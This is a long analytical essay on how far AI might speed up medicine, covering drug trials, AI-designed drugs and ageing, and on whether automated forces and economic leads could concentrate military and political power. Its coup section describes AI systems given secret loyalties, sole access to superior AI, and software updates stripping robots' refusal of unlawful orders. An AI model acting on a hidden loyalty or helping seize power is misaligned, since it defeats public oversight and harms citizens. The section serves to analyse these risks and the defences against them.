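### Why would progress stop at that point?

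Critics of stories about mass unemployment often object that AI would have to happen to stop improving after it could do every job but before it could transform the world in other ways, and that nothing about human abilities makes them a natural stopping point. Results on the math benchmark FrontierMath support this objection. The best AI went from solving 5% of the hardest problems to nearly all of them in 14 months, with no long pause at the level of a good mathematician.

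People who worry about such futures reply that they don't assume AI progress stops. In their scenario, machines take the jobs and keep getting smarter, but this doesn't give anyone their job back. AI might even do AI research at unprecedented speed. But if a lack of intelligence were holding back little else in the world, most people wouldn't notice the difference.

This is a good defence of the political half of bounded progress. Workers lose their bargaining power when machines can replace them, and further progress in AI doesn't restore it. The scientific half is harder to defend this way. Science can stay slow while the machines keep getting smarter only if more intelligence is of little use in the laboratory, or if people stop the machines from doing research.

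The claim that AI would greatly speed up science only after a delay is easier to defend than the claim that it never would. A robot can start work on the day it leaves the factory, while a promising idea in biology still has to go through a long series of experiments. AI could therefore take over most jobs years before it led to major discoveries, even if it were as good at science as at everything else.

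## How fast could medicine improve?

In 2024, Amodei predicted that AI would enable biology and medicine to make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That period begins only when there is an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, so the shortage of AI-made cures in 2026 doesn't count against his prediction. He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most genetic and mental illness, and double the human lifespan to about 150. He thinks cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more. He warns that he didn't use a rigorous method to make these predictions and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

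The forecast rests on his view that more talented researchers could make biology's major discoveries ten times as fast. He adds that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue hundreds at once. He stops at ten times because experiments take time and have to be done in several rounds. Oddly, he is open to 1,000 years of progress in a decade but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year.

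But turning a discovery into a treatment takes years. Biologists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it in late 2023. If that eleven-year gap persisted, no tool that AI invented would lead to an approved medicine within Amodei's ten years. His forecast therefore depends on much faster trials as well as faster discovery.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to find out whether it is worth taking. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators authorized them after nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, and he expects very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish.

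Amodei doesn't seem to have revised the forecast since. In January 2026, he recalled it in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a dream worth having before turning to the dangers. In September he told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. That is vaguer than the original forecast but doesn't withdraw it.

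### From an idea to an approved drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes typical figures for each phase of human trials, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces. Before the trials, going from choosing a target in the body to settling on a molecule takes three to four years, according to Singh (2026) in *AI in drug discovery*. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* says it traditionally takes four to five years to get a molecule that people can take, so animal and safety tests add roughly a year.

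| Stage | Usual length | Share that moves on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–4 years | | Thought and laboratory work |
| Animal and safety tests | About 1 year | | Laboratory work and waiting for animals |
| Phase 1: is it safe in 20–100 people? | Several months | 70% | Waiting for bodies to respond |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work in up to several hundred patients? | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Recruiting, then waiting for bodies to respond |
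| Phase 3: is it better than the alternative in 300–3,000 patients? | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Recruiting, then waiting for bodies to respond |
| FDA review | Often about a year | Most | Reading and judgement |

Multiplying the three shares implies that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials are approved. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials, aim to improve success of human studies* gives a higher approval rate of around 12%, which it reports has changed little in decades. The two figures probably cover different drugs and years. By either figure, about nine in ten drugs fail in people after doing well in the laboratory. Companies spend some $140 billion a year on human trials, much of it on drugs that never reach the market.

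AI could shorten the wait for each drug or increase the number of drugs that arrive each year. Suppose discovery takes 5 years, and trials and review take 8. If AI cuts discovery to 0.5 years, a new drug takes 8.5 years instead of 13. Patients get every future drug 4.5 years earlier, but this gain happens only once. After that, the same number of trials produces the same number of drugs a year as before.

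If AI instead raises the share of drugs that succeed in trials from 10% to 30%, three times as many are approved each year from the same number entering trials. Each drug still takes as long to be approved.

Waiting for results matters most when researchers have to learn from one attempt before making the next. Amodei expects a good treatment to need "a few tries" in patients. His forecast of five to ten years leaves time for five to ten successive tries if each takes a year, but at most one if each takes 8.5 years. The forecast therefore depends more on how quickly people can find out whether a drug works than on how clever AI becomes.

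### How short could a trial be?

Statistics support Amodei's point that more effective drugs can be tested in smaller trials. Suppose 20% of patients with some illness die within a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that cuts the death rate to 18%, researchers need about 6,000 patients on the drug and 6,000 without it. If the drug cuts the rate to 2%, they need about 45 in each group.

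Finding side effects is harder to speed up. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. If a harm takes five years to appear, they must follow patients for at least that long to find it. The COVID vaccines also had unusual advantages. Governments paid for factories before the trial results were available, and the virus was spreading so fast that enough participants soon caught it to show whether the vaccines worked.

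Much of a trial's length, however, isn't set by biology. In autumn 2026, doctors in China began giving patients rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for a fatal lung disease, in a Phase 3 trial (City News Service, *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*, 2026). Each of the 320 patients takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but the trial will run until the end of 2029. About two thirds of that time must therefore be spent on things like finding patients, starting them at different dates and analysing the results. The trial has 47 sites, so each needs only about seven patients. If every site found them in the first three months, the trial could be over in about a year and a half.

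### What have AI-designed drugs achieved so far?

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA is due to decide on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. One earlier AI candidate got no further than Phase 1, and another failed in Phase 2.

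Rentosertib fits the label better. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says AI both picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. The company went from target to drug candidate in 18 months and tested only 78 molecules. The Phase 2 trial enrolled 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Over the trial, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo, as DonanımHaber reports from the paper in *Nature Medicine*.

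That is encouraging, since existing drugs do little to slow the disease. But the researchers divided the 71 patients among several doses and a placebo, so each result comes from a small group, and promising drugs often fail at the next stage of testing.

Across many drugs, AI's record in clinical trials is mixed. City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only 40% passed Phase 2, about the same as other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports more recent Phase 2 success rates of 45% for companies built around AI and 29% for the whole industry. Both samples are small. Taken at face value, and if the Phase 3 success rate didn't change, these results would mean between 1.2 and 1.9 times as many approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials.

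AI has helped more in Phase 1, plausibly because that phase mostly tests whether a molecule is safe, and chemists can design for safety. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether researchers understood the disease. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in chemistry, says there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, accepts that AI hasn't yet shown a higher success rate in patients, and says too few AI drugs have finished late-stage trials to tell.

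### The enzyme that two groups found

Anthropic reported on 23 September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents looked through more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20, according to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026).

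One agent found a row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, which scientists also first noticed as a strange repeat in bacterial DNA. The enzyme was already known, but Anthropic claimed that the whole system of enzyme, partner gene and repeats was new, and named it ART. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs.

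Within days, Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, gives some evidence for independence. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude reading the raw DNA and recognising the repeats, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent could see the pattern itself, but weaker evidence that it had never met the idea, because an agent that already knew of the idea could also have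 found the repeats. Settling that would require checking whether anything from the Copenhagen team's conversations reached the model.

For medicine, the dispute over whether Claude found the system unaided matters less than the laboratory work and trials that would follow. Nobody knows what ART does, though the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", and other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper. Even if Claude had no help, doing in a day what would take an expert weeks or months saves little of a process that took decades for CRISPR. Saving more would require faster laboratory work and trials.

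### Why ageing is a harder case

Amodei's boldest prediction is a human lifespan of 150 years. He points out that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, and that doubling it again would continue the trend. He also argues that such a lifespan is biologically possible, citing existing drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles that live for 200 years.

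The trend is the weakest of these arguments. Most of the 20th-century gain came from preventing child deaths, as Amodei accepts, and that gain can't be repeated. In adults, the yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. Halving the risk at every age would therefore add only about eight years of life, and removing 95% of it would add about 35. To add 75 years, medicine would have to cut the risk more than 600-fold or slow the doubling. Curing diseases one at a time won't do that, so a treatment would have to slow ageing.

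Testing such a treatment is slow because researchers have to wait to see whether fewer people die. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If a drug cut that by a fifth, researchers who followed people for five years would need about 3,000 in each group to be fairly sure of detecting the effect. To get an answer in one year, they would need about 17,000. In 40-year-olds, who die about a tenth as often, they would need ten times as many. A very rich society could run trials that large, but they would only show that the drug lowers the risk of dying soon. The longest human life on record is 122 years, so a 90-year-old who started treatment today would take 32 years to equal it. Amodei himself notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his ten-year period without yet being able to know it.

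His way round this is to use a biomarker of ageing, a measurement in blood or tissue that shows within months whether a person is ageing more slowly. Researchers could then try a treatment, check the marker and try again. But a drug can improve a marker without improving health. Novartis' drug pelacarsen lowers the blood level of lipoprotein(a), a carrier of cholesterol, but in September 2026 the company announced that the drug had not reduced major heart attacks or strokes in patients at genetic risk.

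A marker of ageing would be harder to trust than that one, because it takes only a few years to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks, but much longer to see whether it extends life. Optimists can answer that researchers could check a marker against blood samples stored decades ago from people who have since died. That would show which markers predict death, but not whether lowering a marker postpones death, which is where pelacarsen failed. Sceptics also doubt that a drug that works in rats, which live about three years, will do as much for humans, who already live about eighty.

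### Ways round the wait

AI is already shortening the laboratory stages. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two outside companies made and tested proteins that Claude had designed to stick to 15 targets, and the designs worked for 14. Testing still took weeks, and a protein that sticks to its target needs much more work before it could become a drug. Research institutes also use AI agents for tedious work. At the Allen Institute, agents analyse and label data, a task that can make a project take years, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). Robots could run such laboratories day and night, but this helps only with the first two rows of the table.

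Simulated patients could help with the rest. A start-up called BioinvestGPT builds virtual patients from DNA data and runs a trial on them in a month or less. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several real trials before the results came out, and KSL reports that it was right about five of the first six, missing only the pelacarsen trial. It correctly predicted the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that Novartis' chief executive had expected to earn $5 billion a year.

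Publishing predictions in advance is the right way to test such a system, but six predictions is a very small sample. Four of the six drugs disappointed, so anyone who always predicted disappointment would have been right four times.

If the accuracy held up, though, simulation would speed up medicine more than any plausible saving in discovery time. Suppose that 12 of every 100 candidates would win approval and 88 would fail, and that a simulation judges five sixths of each group correctly. It would pass 10 of the good drugs and about 15 of the bad ones. Companies would then get 10 approvals from 25 trials, a success rate of 40%, instead of 12 from 100. They would lose two good drugs, but they could afford to screen four times as many candidates. Spending on AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, but according to the consultancy McKinsey, most of it goes to designing molecules,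 where the technology works best, rather than to predicting which candidates will succeed.

The simplest way to speed up medical progress is to run more trials. An economy ten times the size of today's could run ten times as many for the same share of its income, and robots could do much of the nursing, testing and record-keeping. Volunteers would be easy to find for common diseases, since a thousand trials of 1,000 people each would need only one in 8,000 of the world's people. But for a disease that affects only a few hundred people worldwide, the number of patients would limit the trials, however much money was available.

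Regulators have also taken small steps, but none yet lets a company replace patients with a simulation. In January 2025 the FDA drafted rules for judging AI evidence in drug applications, and that December it qualified its first AI tool for use in trials, one that helps pathologists score liver biopsies, as Singh reports. In autumn 2026, US health regulators announced several measures to speed up trials, and these might eventually allow the use of predictive AI. Regulators could save far more time by accepting biomarkers as proof of benefit, but if they had done so with pelacarsen, doctors might now be prescribing an expensive drug that doesn't prevent heart attacks.

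### What would count as slow?

In the story by Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, medicine in 2035 advances three times as fast as in the mid-2020s. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, according to Amodei, and the table shows what would happen if this decline sped up in step with medicine.

| Pace of medicine | Years of progress in a decade | Fall in cancer death rate over the decade |
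|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 | 18% |
| Three times today's | 30 | 45% |
| Ten times today's | 100 | 87% |

Nearly halving cancer deaths in ten years would be the greatest success in the history of cancer medicine. It looks limited only beside the bottom row. (Even at ten times today's pace, the fall would stop short of the 95% that Amodei thinks possible, which at 2% a year would take almost 150 years' worth of progress.)

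People would be "not much healthier" after decades of automation only if medicine kept improving at close to today's pace. This could happen if AI made discovery almost instant but companies ran the same number of trials with the same success rate. Patients would get their one-off gain of four or five years, and then progress would return to its usual pace. But in a world of cheap robots, this would require either that someone chose not to run more trials or that biology was so difficult that testing several times as many drugs hardly helped. The second is possible for Alzheimer's disease and quite likely for ageing, but hard to believe of medicine as a whole.

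Even if drug discovery became much faster, patients would not benefit for years. If trials and review still took eight years when AI took over most work, the new drugs reaching patients for most of the following decade would already have been discovered by people and today's AI.

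## Would automated forces concentrate military power?

Armies might automate much faster than medicine improves. A new drug needs years of trials, but an army can see within seconds whether a drone has hit a truck and use the result to train thousands of machines. Robots that could do most civilian jobs could also do most of the work of soldiers, police officers and tax inspectors.

Military power could then become concentrated in two ways. Inside a country, a small group could seize control with very little help. Between countries, the one with the most automated factories could build enough weapons to dominate the rest. Either could happen without the other, since a dictator with robot police could rule a weak country, and a democracy could have an overwhelming military lead over its rivals.

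### When soldiers refuse

A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs commanders to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out and police to make arrests. Officials have to keep paying them all from taxes on other people's work. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist.

The last Russian tsar, Nicholas II, lost his throne this way. On 11 March 1917, soldiers in the capital, Petrograd, obeyed orders to fire on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning one regiment mutinied, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides. Nicholas abdicated three days later.

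In Germany three years later, officials and workers refused to cooperate with a coup. Rebel troops occupied Berlin, the army wouldn't fire on them, and the elected government fled. But civil servants ignored the rebels' orders, the central bank wouldn't give them money, and millions of workers went on strike. The rebels gave up within days.

Refusing orders doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him, found commanders who would obey and crushed the protests, killing hundreds of people or more.

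A ruler can't be sure who will obey. Suppose a crackdown needs ten commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 35%. If a single commander could send machines to do the whole job, the chance would be 90%. Real commanders watch one another, so both mutiny and obedience tend to spread, but a ruler who needs fewer people still takes less risk.

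The online book *Liberty by Design* calls such unwritten checks "implicit guardrails" and argues that automation will remove them. Its claim that most soldiers would never fire on civilians is too strong, since the regiment that began the Petrograd mutiny had fired on the crowd the day before. But a ruler still has to worry that soldiers who obey such an order once might refuse the next time.

Automation would remove these checks at different times. Replacing soldiers and police with robots would remove the people who might refuse orders, and replacing officials with AI would remove those who might leak information. Strikes would keep their force until machines also did nearly all the essential work, because even a ruler with a robot army would depend on workers such as those who repair power lines.

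### Using AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways that AI could help a small group take over a country:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into AI systems that the army or government then adopts.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at things like strategy and cyberattack.

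Sole access depends most on rapid AI progress. If AI stalled around human level and several companies had similar models, keeping one private would give its owner little advantage. But personal or secret loyalty requires only machines that can do a soldier's or an official's job, so both would remain possible under bounded progress. A head of state would be especially well placed, because he could replace soldiers openly and legally for years, citing lower costs and fewer casualties.

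Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, to check them for secret loyalties and to protect them from tampering. They also want governments to make military AI follow the law and to divide control of it among several people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

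Machines could in principle refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. They can't be threatened with prison, and if they all ran the same software, a government couldn't replace a robot that refused with a more obedient one. But anyone who could change that software could remove the refusal from the whole army at once. Robot soldiers that received new software several times a day, like the robots in *A Medium Scenario*, would be only as law-abiding as the people who approved the updates. A legal limit would therefore protect the public only if no single person could alter the software and outsiders could inspect it.

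Rival factions within the state could also restrain one another. Dictators have often kept several armed forces under separate commanders so that no general could overthrow them, and a democracy could divide its robots in the same way. Dividing them would make them harder to coordinate in a war. The safeguard would fail if all the forces bought their AI from one company and someone there had given it a secret loyalty.

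AI companies can refuse orders too. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Such a refusal limits the government only while it has no other supplier.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would also have to trust the AI to hand over the power it had seized, and would have few people left to keep the AI under control. This might deter cautious plotters, but people who attempt coups already risk prison or death, so they may accept this risk too.

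### The weapons of 2026 still need people

Drones have changed how armies fight, but no army can yet do without people. Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024, by its government's count, and its commanders credit drones with most Russian casualties. People fly most of the drones. In some models, the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. People also arm, launch and repair the drones, and infantry still hold the ground.

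Larger programmes are moving towards more autonomy. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. China has put AI into the systems that manage its warships, uses language models to evaluate threats and is developing autonomous systems for surveillance and strike. These details come from a February 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, cited in the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. A Pentagon directive requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defence secretary could change it.

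So far, cheap drones have probably helped weaker forces more than stronger ones. Ukraine has held off Russia, whose economy is more than ten times the size of its own. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked nuclear-capable bombers at their bases. But this advantage might not survive full automation. A small force can surprise a large one with a hundred drones, but it would struggle against an opponent that made a million a week and needed nobody to fly them.

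### How an industrial lead becomes a military lead

The US government already treats AI as an economic contest between countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries' economies grew faster than the rest, and says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance". A large enough economic lead could give a country a decisive military advantage, the ability to defeat or coerce all others without unacceptable losses.

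Suppose two rivals start with equal output. One grows by 30% a year and the other by 10%, and both spend the same share of output on weapons.

| | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output after 5 years | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Output after 10 years | 13.8 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Weapons bought over the 10 years, in multiples of the starting annual budget | 55 | 17.5 | 3.2 |

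After ten years, the leader produces about 5.3 times as much as the rival. Its lead in weapons is smaller because both countries bought many of their weapons when their economies were closer in size. If the leader spent 3% of its output on its military, the rival would need to spend 16% of its own to match the leader's current spending. That is a heavy burden in peacetime, but countries at war have often spent more.

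A simple model of combat shows what a 3.2-fold lead might be worth. Suppose two forces have equally good weapons, and each destroys enemy weapons at a rate proportional to its own numbers. If the larger force starts with A weapons and the smaller with B, then the number the larger force has left when it has destroyed the smaller is

√(A² − B²)

Under Lanchester's square law, a force with 3.2 times as many weapons as its opponent loses only 5% of its weapons, and a force with 5.3 times as many loses 2%. The law overstates the larger side's advantage because real defenders dig in, hide and choose where to fight.

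The leader in this example needs no scientific breakthrough. Its factories could keep making the drones, missiles and ships that engineers already know how to build, and it could grow faster by investing more of its output. In the simple growth model used earlier, with cheap machines (A = 1), a country that invests 35% of its output grows by 30%, and one that invests 15% grows by 10%.

Automating combat matters as much as automating factories. A country that could suddenly afford fourteen times as many ships would soon run out of sailors, but automated ships wouldn't need any. Leaders might also go to war more readily if they were risking machines instead of their own citizens.

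A fivefold economic lead seems to be a large advantage in war, but it doesn't guarantee victory. In 1941, the American economy was between five and six times the size of Japan's. The United States built far more aircraft and warships and won, though the war took nearly four years. Russia has had a much bigger economic lead over Ukraine without winning, partly because richer countries have sent Ukraine weapons and money.

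### How likely is such a large gap?

A gap of 20 percentage points in growth is a strong assumption. In one set of simulations by RAND, an American research organization, embracing AI agents made an economy grow only 3.8 points faster. After ten years at that gap, the leader's economy would be about 1.4 times as large as that of a rival that started at the same size.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, modelled competition between two economies in which AI can fully replace human labour. The leader starts three months to two years ahead in technology, AI deployment and hardware. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of simulations, depending on the length of the head start and how easily investors could move their money.

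These figures depend on the assumptions Sytsma chose to test, so they aren't probabilities. In 96% of the cases where the gap reached 100-fold, a lead in AI technology widened by itself, as it might if AI kept improving AI. But because of the range he chose for this effect, about five eighths of all the simulations included it. Among the roughly 1,500 without it, 82, or about 5%, reached a 100-fold gap. In nearly all of those 82, the leader kept reinvesting its extra income in hardware.

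Bounded progress, in which AI doesn't rapidly improve itself, therefore makes overwhelming economic dominance much less likely in this model. It also makes the leader easier to stop. Sytsma tested a scenario in which the follower waits until it is five times poorer than the leader, then strongly restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains. This prevented a 100-fold income gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of those with it. But a country might need far less than 100 times its rival's income to win a war.

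### Could the others catch up?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the largest economy pulls further ahead. But trade makes countries grow more as a single large economy would, so the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. The United States now has about a quarter. Forethought suggests that the US could reach about 70% if AI gave it a boost like the one Britain got from the Industrial Revolution, or could pass half together with its allies.

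Rivals can also copy AI much faster than they could once copy steam engines. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best openly available models about four months behind the best closed ones. That delay matters more the faster the leading economy grows. At 30% annual growth, a country four months behind produces about 8% less than the leader. If output doubles every year, it produces 21% less, and if output doubled every month, it would produce only a sixteenth as much. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who get further apart downhill even though the time between them stays the same.

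One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, argues that spying and copying happen at an ordinary human pace and so would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. That is a good reply if growth becomes extremely fast, but at the growth rates in *A Medium Scenario*, a delay of a few months matters much less. Factories are harder to copy than software, though. Anyone can download an open model in a day, but a country with the same AI as its rival and half as many robots still has to build the rest.

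The leading country's companies would probably help other countries catch up. Forethought points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could make a lot of money by, for example, showing a German manufacturer how to build robots in its existing factory, but the robots would then be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would hurt its companies, so it is easier to imagine a dictatorship making it than a democracy with competing firms.

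Dependence on foreign supplies also limits the leader. Advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan and require Dutch machines, while China processes most of the rare earths used in drone and robot motors. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If only the leader in the example above suffered that loss, its 5.3-fold lead would shrink to 1.8-fold. But with several years' warning, an automated economy could build replacements for much of what it imported, and a country that planned to dominate others would have a strong reason to do so.

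### What nuclear weapons can and can't prevent

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that a richer country could conquer the rest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the policy experts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy explain that deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear war.

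To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy all the other side's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles. Destroying all the weapons is particularly hard when some are on submarines. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, an attacker would face a roughly 10% chance that at least one survived to retaliate.

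Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the high cost of countering nuclear weapons has protected them more than physical limits have. If AI cuts the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, a leading country could afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI lowered the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack.

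Pimpale's evidence supports a smaller fall in cost. Research, development and administration make up about 50% to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. He expects parts to get cheaper too, because design and testing account for much of their price. But a tenfold fall would probably also require robots in the factories, which full automation would provide but his forecast doesn't assume.

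A much richer country wouldn't need costs to fall that far. If its output were 5.3 times its rival's, it could buy a $10 million interceptor for each of its rival's missiles by spending about twice the share of output that the rival spent on the missiles. If the interceptor's price halved, the two shares would be about equal. So an industrial lead could make missile defence affordable without any breakthrough. But the defence would have to be almost perfect to keep the country safe. If the rival fired 500 warheads and 2% got through, ten could hit cities.

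The rival could also respond by building more missiles, jamming the sensors or using underwater loudspeakers to imitate its own submarines. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick finds that missile submarines are likely to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. Lalwani adds that a very fast AI takeoff could weaken this deterrent, since rivals might not have time to respond. Slower progress in AI gives them that time, so nuclear deterrence is more likely to hold under bounded progress than after an intelligence explosion.

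Deterrence doesn't prevent every attack, even on a nuclear power. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats Ukraine's raid on the Russian bombers as a failure of deterrence. The raid shows that a country without nuclear weapons may dare to destroy some of a rival's nuclear forces. But it left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact and didn't threaten the Russian government's survival, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone would risk a full-scale attack.

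An attempt to escape deterrence could be dangerous long before it succeeded. Horowitz (2026) argues that the less confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed. A country that saw its rival building thousands of interceptors might also prepare to launch its missiles at the first sign of attack, in which case a false alarm could start a war.

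Nuclear weapons also protect only some people. Nine countries have them, and the rest either depend on an ally's weapons or have no nuclear protection. Nor do nuclear weapons protect citizens from their own government if it has replaced its soldiers with machines.

### Why would an oligarchy last?

In *A Medium Scenario*, nobody becomes dictator. The heads of the largest AI companies are content with what they have and wary of the government's weapons. Less powerful oligarchs have no weapon or tactic that would let them overtake the others. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues describe power as only somewhat more concentrated than in early 2025, though on a par with the worst eras of history if they leave out the effects of AI-generated propaganda.

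The ceiling on machine intelligence makes this more believable. No company has a superintelligence that could outwit all the others, and nobody has sole access to much better AI that could make a coup easy. The second robot maker is also only two months behind the first in production.

But the explanation works better for the company heads than for the president, who already commands the nuclear weapons and the stealth fighters. Courts in the story have also lost much of their power over the most powerful people. During the 2028 election, a court orders the largest social network to give both presidential campaigns equal access to its advertising, but the owner ignores the order at the suggestion of the president and vice-president. A president who replaced the army with the general-purpose robots released a few months later would no longer have to worry about a mutiny.

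He would, however, depend on the companies that built the robots and updated their software. Their owners would have a lot to lose from a dictatorship and could refuse to supply him, but they would need the government to protect their property. This mutual dependence could sustain an oligarchy for years, so the story's six years of stability are plausible. The oligarchy would be much less secure if the president nationalized the robot companies or one owner secretly kept control of the army's software.

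## What would those who control the machines do with them?

If a few people end up controlling the machines, whether they are company heads, a president or a ruling party, how everyone else lives will depend largely on how much of the machines' output those in control share and how much they spend on science and medicine. They could do either without the other, for example by feeding the whole population well but funding no research.

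### Why the butcher sells you dinner

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that we expect our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an online essay from 2023, argues that automation could leave most people dependent on benevolence. The essay concerns machines of roughly human ability, able to do the work but not to outwit humanity, so its argument applies better to bounded progress than to superintelligence.

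The essay starts from the fact that industrial machines multiply labour. A loom can make one weaver as productive as a thousand, but the mill owner still needs that weaver because the loom produces nothing on its own. Owners also needed workers who could read and customers who could pay. Making other people better off was therefore a good way to get rich, although workers had to fight for their share.

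A machine that replaces the weaver ends this arrangement. In the essay's example, about 10,000 people own all the robots and the AI that runs them. They trade what their robots make with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Strikes would give workers no leverage because the owners wouldn't need their labour, and a robot army wouldn't change sides. Anything other people received, including the basic income that Altman proposed to fund by taxing capital, would depend on the owners' goodwill. Some companies already treat their workers better than they have to, but according to the essay, generous owners will probably remain the exception.

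*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies similar reasoning to governments. It starts from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that taxes workers collects more when it builds schools and roads and keeps its courts honest, while one that relies on oil needs only enough of these things to get the oil to port. If AI companies earned most of a country's income, its government could rely on revenue from them in the same way. Company taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

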